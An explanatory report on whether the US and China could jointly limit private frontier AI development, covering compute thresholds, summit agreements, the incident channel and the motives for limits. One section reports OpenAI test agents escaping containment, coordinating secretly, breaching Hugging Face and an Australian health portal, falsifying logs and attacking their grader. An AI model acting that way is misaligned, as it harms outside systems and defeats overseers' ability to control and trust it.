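# International limits on private AI development among rival states

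## What would it mean for rival states to limit private AI companies?

International limits on private AI development would be rules, agreed by two or more governments, that restrict which AI systems companies may build. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, had no such rule between them in early December 2026. At a summit in September, their leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI events. They put the dialogue on the agenda of a November meeting in Shenzhen. Neither the dialogue nor the channel restricts what companies may train.

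Older arms control mostly dealt with things that states owned, such as warheads and missiles. Private companies own the most capable AI systems and sell them to the public and to the governments that would have to impose the limits. In an agreement between Washington and Beijing, each government would therefore be making promises to the other about the conduct of firms it does not run.

### Who builds frontier AI, and who can give the builders orders

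A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A reasonable list of the American ones is the companies whose leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is included for a different reason, since its main business is designing the chips on which much of the industry trains its models. In China, the leading developers include younger companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and the internet groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

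The US government relies more on private AI developers each year. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that America.gov, the federal portal Trump opened in September, runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company. In a June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump told officials to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including the strongest private models where appropriate. The military wants the models too, and when Anthropic refused to let it use its systems for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the government put the company on a supply-chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

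On 12 June 2026, the US government came close to showing that it can command these firms as well as buy from them. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disputed the grounds but complied, switching both models off for every customer rather than trying to sort users by nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of US export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

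That is real power, but its legal reach was narrow. The directive governed who could use two finished models and did not restrict what Anthropic might train next. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the June order, which includes a clause that bars reading its frontier-model section as authority for mandatory licences or permits to develop or release AI models. Under that section's voluntary scheme, a developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides based on whether it has advanced cyber capabilities. The developer may also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

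Presidents can also apply informal pressure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors in November to take back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. The board had said days earlier that it did not intend to reinstate him, but it then did.

Beijing's formal powers are wider. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation in China to support state intelligence work. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies whose public AI services could sway opinion to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Chinese companies also have far less freedom than Anthropic had to dispute a government order in public. However, the Interim Measures do not apply to AI that a company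 develops without offering it to the Chinese public. In both countries, these powers apply mainly to the release and use of models, whereas a limit on development would have to apply earlier, while a company is still training its model.

### Training compute, chips and data centres

To train a model, a developer runs an enormous quantity of text, code and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, a little at each step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. A common rule of thumb puts it at

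training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25 operations.

*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) describes two bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would restrict systems above 10^25 operations until a federal safety and review process is running. Violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Both bills were still in committee.

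The operations run on specialised chips. A chip such as Nvidia's H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a real training run gets perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10^25 operations would take 10,000 chips about a month. The chips have to be close together in a data centre, a building that provides the fast links, cooling and roughly 15 megawatts of power they need.

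Policymakers are drawn to controlling chips because chips are physical objects. Anyone can easily copy a file of code or model parameters, whereas advanced chips come from very few factories and officials can count them. But compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do. As methods improve, developers get more capable models from the same number of operations, so a threshold that marks the frontier one year may cover ordinary systems a few years later. The location of chips also doesn't reveal who is using them. Chinese developers could rent time on restricted chips in overseas data centres, a gap that the Commerce Department addressed in an interim rule on 16 November.

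### From a speech to a treaty with inspectors

The weakest form of arrangement is the official signal, a public statement by a government or leader about what it intends or accepts, with no legal force. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one on 10 November, when he said in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Signals from one administration can also conflict. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that might constrain innovation.

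A political commitment goes further because governments promise each other something and intend to keep the promise, though it is not legally binding. The other forms create binding rules, which impose duties that have legal consequences if breached. These forms differ in who owes the duty and to whom.

| Form | What a state owes the other state | What a company owes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
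| Official signal | Nothing | Nothing | Bessent's speech of 10 November |
| Political commitment | Good faith; a breach costs trust | Nothing | The US–China incident channel |
| Parallel domestic laws | Nothing in law; either state may repeal its own | A legal duty under its own country's law | The Basel standards on bank capital, which national authorities turn into rules for their banks |
| Treaty | A duty in international law | Usually nothing until domestic law takes the duty up | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectorate |
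| Treaty with inspection and penalties | The same duty, with outside checks and set consequences for a breach | A duty under domestic law, often including a duty to admit inspectors | The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whose inspectors visit private chemical plants |

The rows of the table run roughly from least to most strict for the states, but not for a company. Parallel domestic laws create no legal duty between the governments, yet they bind a developer more tightly than a treaty that the legislature in the developer's country has never put into effect. A treaty adds a duty between the states, so a government that drops the rule at home is in breach of its duty to its rival, and the rival can point this out. Inspection gives the rival a way to detect the breach.

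States make international agreements and owe the duties in them, so those duties reach companies through national law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires the state to authorise and supervise them. SpaceX, which is not a party to the treaty, needs launch licences because American law requires them.

Arrangements far milder than a ban would also depend on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US broadcaster VOA that the incident channel would first require each government to have a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without the domestic duty, a company could keep quiet about an incident,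 and its government might have nothing to pass on. Some American legislators are working on incident reporting. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Representative Lori Trahan was redrafting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand it and to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems in a repeating cycle.

The White House Accord is not in the table because no foreign government is a party to it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each signatory is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, keep an internal team that checks the monitoring, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work. Arnold & Porter points out that regulators or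 private parties might still sue a signatory for deceptive practices if it ignored its public promises, and that customers may write the same terms into their contracts. Under the Accord's text, the steps might one day become law, but this would be American law for companies under American jurisdiction, and China would have made no commitment in return.

### Military limits, export controls and mutual limits

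Discussions of "limiting AI" between the United States and China tend to run together three kinds of limit that have different targets.

Limits on military use restrict how armed forces use AI. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A government can fully honour that principle without restricting what its companies train. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was also about military use, but in that case the company wanted the limit and the government resisted it.

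Export controls are domestic rules that restrict the sale of goods or technology abroad. In AI, they are meant to keep a rival behind, and they do not need the rival's consent. For years the US controls covered chips and the tools behind AI, and the June directive extended them to a model. They burden American companies, but a US developer that loses Chinese customers remains free to build the most powerful model it can. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China. Meanwhile, members of Congress wanted to use the annual defence bill to tighten the rules. One proposal would permanently ban both the sale of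 the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

Under a mutual limit on development, each government restricts its own companies because its rival does the same. For example, Washington and Beijing might each forbid unlicensed training runs above some number of operations, on condition that the other's ban stays in force. In this report, "international limits on private AI development" means only arrangements of this kind. The Sanders–Casar bills would not qualify on their own, because they would restrict American developers whatever China did. They would become part of a mutual limit only if Beijing adopted a matching rule and the two governments made each rule conditional on the other.

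Export controls and mutual limits are easy to confuse because they can use the same instruments. For example, a register of where advanced chips are would help the United States keep them out of China, and would also help each side check that the other was not running a forbidden training project. The two policies differ in who bears the restriction and whether both sides agreed to it.

### Two meanings of superintelligence

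In most proposals for limits, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that scientists use the term in much the same sense. But on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines the new term as US statute already defines "artificial intelligence". That definition, roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, includes spam filters.

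The two usages conflict in the documents that matter for limits. After the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Under the White House's usage, that ban would cover even spam filters. Washington calls its talks with Beijing the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the name doesn't show that the two governments are discussing machines that surpass humanity. Spelling doesn't reliably distinguish the two meanings, because the Straits Times printed Bessent's term for the dialogue as "superintelligence", one word in lower case.

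The US definition may change. Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose statutory wording for "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities of today's strongest systems. Only Congress can enact that wording, and until it does, the renaming places no duty on any company.

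## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Since 2023, American and Chinese leaders have agreed to hold talks about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep people in charge of certain military decisions. They have not agreed to limit what any company may develop. Most of the agreements consist of a sentence or two in documents that each government wrote separately. The evidence for the most recent one, from November 2026, is what one American official told a television interviewer.

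### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the American government's account, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. The Chinese government's account listed a government dialogue on AI among the meeting's results. Officials held the talks six months later, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest.

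The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, one official from the National Security Council and one from the State Department led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies took part, but only in a supporting role. In its reading, Beijing treated the dialogue largely as a way to steady the overall relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington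 wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The two sides issued no joint statement. Chinese officials used the meeting to object to American restrictions on their country's AI sector, a complaint they were still making in November 2026.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The leaders set up no inspections or follow-up body. Before the talks of September 2026, Asia Society called the affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

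The Geneva talks had no second round. Asia Society reports that neither the channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of administration in January 2025. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue, given how fast the technology was advancing.

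### Beijing in May 2026 and the first talks in September

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). There is less American evidence of this agreement. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with a general pledge of strategic stability. An agency summary of the fact sheet, Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, mentions trade boards, rare earths, Boeing aircraft, farm purchases, Iran and North Korea, but not AI.

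Officials held their first AI talks four months later, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent led for the United States, opposite Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations with Washington. Paul Triolo, the China technology specialist, had expected them to do little more than settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States sufficiently regulated its most advanced models, a concern about the conduct of private companies rather than armies.

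Bessent called the discussions "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, the series of meetings where they also negotiate tariffs. The ministry promised to keep in close contact on follow-up work through the same mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

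The AI talks have moved from security officials and diplomats to trade negotiators. This helps because Bessent and He, unlike the Geneva delegations, meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But AI is now negotiated alongside tariffs and chips. A breakdown in the trade talks might stop the AI talks too, and either government could withhold cooperation on AI safety to win trade concessions.

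### One September agreement, two texts

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", and interprets this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts that Trump had recently called warnings of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media had dismissed similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as fearmongering to help the United States.

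The two governments published separate lists of the summit's results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose wording also appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and China's State Council used the same words on AI.

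| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Stage reached | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Task | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
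| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Word for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item; "AI" throughout |

The different names probably don't change what the dialogue covers. The last row is more troubling because the White House reported that the two leaders had agreed on a term, but the Chinese government then published a text that didn't mention the agreement and used the other term three times. Since the two governments' records differ even on an agreement about vocabulary, outsiders have reason to be careful with any agreement that only one of them reports.

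The two governments' texts are very short and match on the points that matter for safety. Neither government defined an incident, named an official to run the channel or set a deadline for giving a warning. The dialogue requires them to "exchange views", which they could do without agreeing on anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

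The Chinese text also records that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", though this separate line would not be for AI companies. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the result might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA.

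### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said it would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). Besides the exchange on pre-release testing, he expected an exchange on how to keep human judgment in command of the technology.

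Testing before release is the item in the record closest to a frontier developer's work. If American and Chinese testers learned each other's methods, they might eventually agree on a common test, which a later rule could require companies to pass. But Bessent was describing what he expected, in prepared remarks written by his government alone. An exchange of methods would not oblige either government to make a company run a test or to stop a model that failed one.

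Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the meeting lasted an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese government's written account, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua attributed this to Xi alone and reported no reply from Trump on AI. The only new joint commitment in the account is to map out an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

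A day later, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous for major military actions. Later in the interview, he described it as an agreement that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement is not in Xinhua's account, and VOA reported that it was not in any written statement released after the talks.

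Bessent's versions differ in ways that would matter to a commander. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a single target, while "major military operation" might cover only the order to start a campaign. "Involved" is also weaker than "control," the word used in the Lima statement, because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless the two countries define which decisions must be left to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

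Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described. Xi's public formula, that AI should always remain under human control, is broad enough to include it. But the Lima statement appeared in both governments' accounts, so either could quote it back to the other, which neither can do with the Shenzhen understanding. The leaders were also willing to put military matters in writing that week. On the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

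### The November round and the state of the channel

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI by the end of November, but public evidence does not show whether it took place. Bessent had said before the leaders' meeting that it would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count Trump and Xi's discussion of AI there as the exchange. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had travelled with Trump. It is also possible that officials met separately without announcing it, or did not meet at all.

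A separate November round remains unconfirmed, as does any list of who attended it. Xinhua's account of the summit doesn't mention one, and neither do the reports of Bessent's interview, although he was listing the trip's achievements and a completed round would have been an obvious one to include. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video link on 13 November. The lack of any mention is only weak evidence that no separate round took place, because officials often keep early talks private.

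There is no sign that the incident channel is in use either. The governments agreed in September to establish it, but on 10 November Bessent still described it as something they were setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the channel. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

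### What an incident channel would need

Suppose an American company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. OpenAI's agents did something similar to the American platform Hugging Face in July. For a warning to reach the hospital, the company would have to notice the break-in and tell the US government. An official who understands the report would then have to decide whether it is serious enough to pass on to Beijing. Someone there would have to receive the warning, believe it and get it to the people defending the hospital. If any of these steps fails, the Chinese government may see only an attack from American servers.

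As Triolo pointed out, the companies' duty to report has to come from domestic law. Existing laws only partly provide it. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but the reports go to a state agency and 15 days is far too long for a warning. China has required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025. That is closer to the speed a channel needs, but the rule covers network security in general, and an AI system can misbehave without breaching a network.

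The two governments would also need a shared threshold for reporting incidents, and the experts who have proposed one disagree. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would have Washington report a break-in before it hurt anyone, while Chan's might let it wait until the hospital had shut down. A low threshold gives earlier warnings, but each warning gives a rival information about weaknesses in an American or Chinese company's systems, so both governments will be tempted to set the threshold high.

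Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is much better suited to accidents, since a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it. That government could also use the channel to claim the attack was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

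To be believed, a warning would probably have to come with evidence, such as logs of the agent's actions and the instructions it received. A diplomat without technical training could pass on the warning but could not judge whether the logs supported it. Triolo thought each side would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in an existing AI safety institution. The logs also belong to a private company and may reveal how its models work. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

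Before the September talks, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposed a standing body that would draw on the experience of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. It argues that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The maritime talks support part of that argument, since they still exist after nearly three decades. But Beijing suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has therefore withheld communication when relations were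 bad, which is when an AI warning would matter most.

### "Globalist regulation" and the November chip rule

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that he told Fox News the same week that both he and Xi wanted regulations. Back in Washington on 20 November, he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins".

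These remarks are easier to reconcile if Trump objects specifically to international bodies and multilateral rules. He could then accept safeguards negotiated with Xi alone, and he has described the two countries as the only leading players. But his phrase "anything to control or stifle" counts against this reading, because it would include a cap on training runs even if only two governments signed it. He has not said which safeguards he would accept.

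Bessent has given a reason for refusing limits on American companies. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), he says that America's best protection against foreign AI is for its laboratories "to maintain their substantial lead", and calls them "our shield". If he is right, a government that slowed its own developers would weaken its own defences. Bessent made this argument in the interview in which he announced the military understanding. He saw no conflict between the two because he thinks human involvement in military operations has "nothing to do with competition". Limits on development, however, clearly affect competition. Chan thought that Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more room to approve talks with Beijing, but that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

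On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule meant to keep Chinese developers short of computing power. It increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with China, directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule.

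The dialogue can evidently survive some new restrictions, since Beijing did not cancel the summit over this one. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could obtain under licence, and that they were ordering few while China built up its own chip industry. Cui Fan, a trade economist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. Trump's and Bessent's statements fit that description well.

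### Does any of this limit what a company may develop?

Nothing the two governments have agreed so far limits private AI development. At Woodside, Geneva, Beijing and Washington they promised to talk, and in Washington they also promised to warn each other of incidents. The Lima statement and the reported Shenzhen understanding concern military use, not what models companies may train. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would not require developers to do anything.

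The chip rule of 16 November is a legally binding export control that Washington imposed on its own, not a mutual limit. It may slow development in China by making computing power harder to get. But a Chinese developer that trained a frontier model on chips made in China would break no promise Beijing has made to Washington.

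## Why would rival governments want to limit their own companies?

A government that limits its own frontier developers gives up some growth and tax revenue, and perhaps some military strength. It might still do so because it fears what those companies could do, which would give it a reason to restrict them whatever its rival does. Or it might fear the rival's companies more, and accept limits at home in exchange for limits abroad. Officials and advisers in both capitals have voiced both fears, though most were arguing for something milder than a cap on development.

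### An accident that crosses borders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran with reduced safeguards, behind controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around those controls, communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

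OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They organised the attack on a secret messaging board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which draws partly on an analysis by the independent research firms METR and Redwood Research. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) recounts that they also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance, and that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments, and the agents reached outside systems other than Hugging Face's, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

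Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australian officials could respond to the breach, but they had no power to require precautions beforehand from an American company training and testing its models in the United States. An agent with internet access can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one next door. The developer's home government gains tax revenue and prestige, and it has less reason to pay for precautions that mostly protect foreigners. Economists call this kind of spillover an externality. A mutual limit is one remedy, because each government then takes on costs partly for the benefit of the other's citizens.

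Australia is also an American ally, so the breach was easier to treat as an accident than the same breach in a Chinese ministry would have been.

Amodei says the July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He is alarmed because he projects that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A government that doubts this projection could reasonably demand only better containment and faster reporting. But the incident exposes a gap in rules that apply only once a company releases a model, because this model was not on sale when it did its damage.

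Some people close to the US government worry about losing control of AI. Paul Christiano, a government technology adviser, warned in September of a serious risk that rapid AI progress would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, according to Kommersant's *Дональд Трамп не видит в искусственном интеллекте угрозы для человечества*. Trump said at the time that he was not at all worried about such threats but was worried about losing the race to China. Outside government, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe in *Ahead of Beijing* how they traveled to China shortly before the May summit and made the American case for treating loss of control as a common problem. In China, Xiao, a security specialist at Tsinghua University, argues that the risks of frontier models cross borders, which makes sustained dialogue a strategic necessity.

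Washington also has a more competitive reason to talk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This is an argument for attending the talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose little during them.

### Terrorists, criminals and hackers

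Preventing misuse by non-state actors is politically the easiest motive for rival governments to share, because neither gains when a terrorist group obtains a powerful model. The chair's statement from this year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai called for more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre. China's updated AI safety framework of September 2025 warns that AI could make it easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The voluntary scheme in the US executive order of June singles out models for their cyber capabilities.

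A demonstration in September gave Chinese officials a concrete example of an AI-assisted attack. Calif, a small California security company, used AI tools to build an attack that could take over an account on WeChat, the app that much of daily life in China depends on. The user would see only an incoming call from someone on their contact list. Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, which dealt with the flaw quickly. Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* presents the episode as evidence that risk-sharing across the Pacific can work.

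Calif's chief executive thought that curtailing AI development would be "the wrong lesson", because AI can also find and fix such flaws. He has a point, since governments worried about who uses a model can restrict access, require safeguards and make companies disclose vulnerabilities without stopping anyone from training. The case for limiting development gets stronger when those measures fail. For instance, once a company publishes a model's parameters or a thief steals them, the company cannot recall them or stop others from removing the safeguards.

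### Companies that outgrow the state

Governments seldom admit that they fear their own companies, so the evidence for this motive is mostly their behavior. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an American administration punished a developer that tried to set terms for the military. In September Trump wrote that his administration had stopped people in AI, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from doing bad or potentially bad things and would keep doing so, according to 24 Chasa's *Тръмп се обяви за човек с високо IQ*.

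Beijing has a longer record of limiting its own companies. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, less than two weeks after Ma publicly criticised financial regulation. A tougher campaign against the big internet companies followed, and Chinese AI developers know this history.

A government may want to control an AI company without wanting it to build less. It might respond to an unruly developer by taking over its work, which would leave the dangerous capability in place under state control. A government can also discipline a domestic firm without its rival's permission. An international agreement would help mainly by reducing the strategic disadvantage of doing so. A president who worries that curbing American developers would hand the lead to China would risk less if China were curbing its own.

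### Voters, legislators and AI workers

Domestic pressure is stronger in the United States, and much of it is about data centres. Large companies have been building them in small towns, and the resulting worries cross party lines in an election year, according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). People who object to a nearby data centre may have no view on superintelligence, but their objections could still slow American development without matching restraint in China.

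Other pressure concerns the models themselves. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for legislation to slow development, Kommersant reports. In September, a group of Democratic legislators urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess in order to pass safeguards, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, two prominent Chinese scholars of AI governance, to a Capitol Hill discussion in the spring. They argued that no country could manage the risks alone, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

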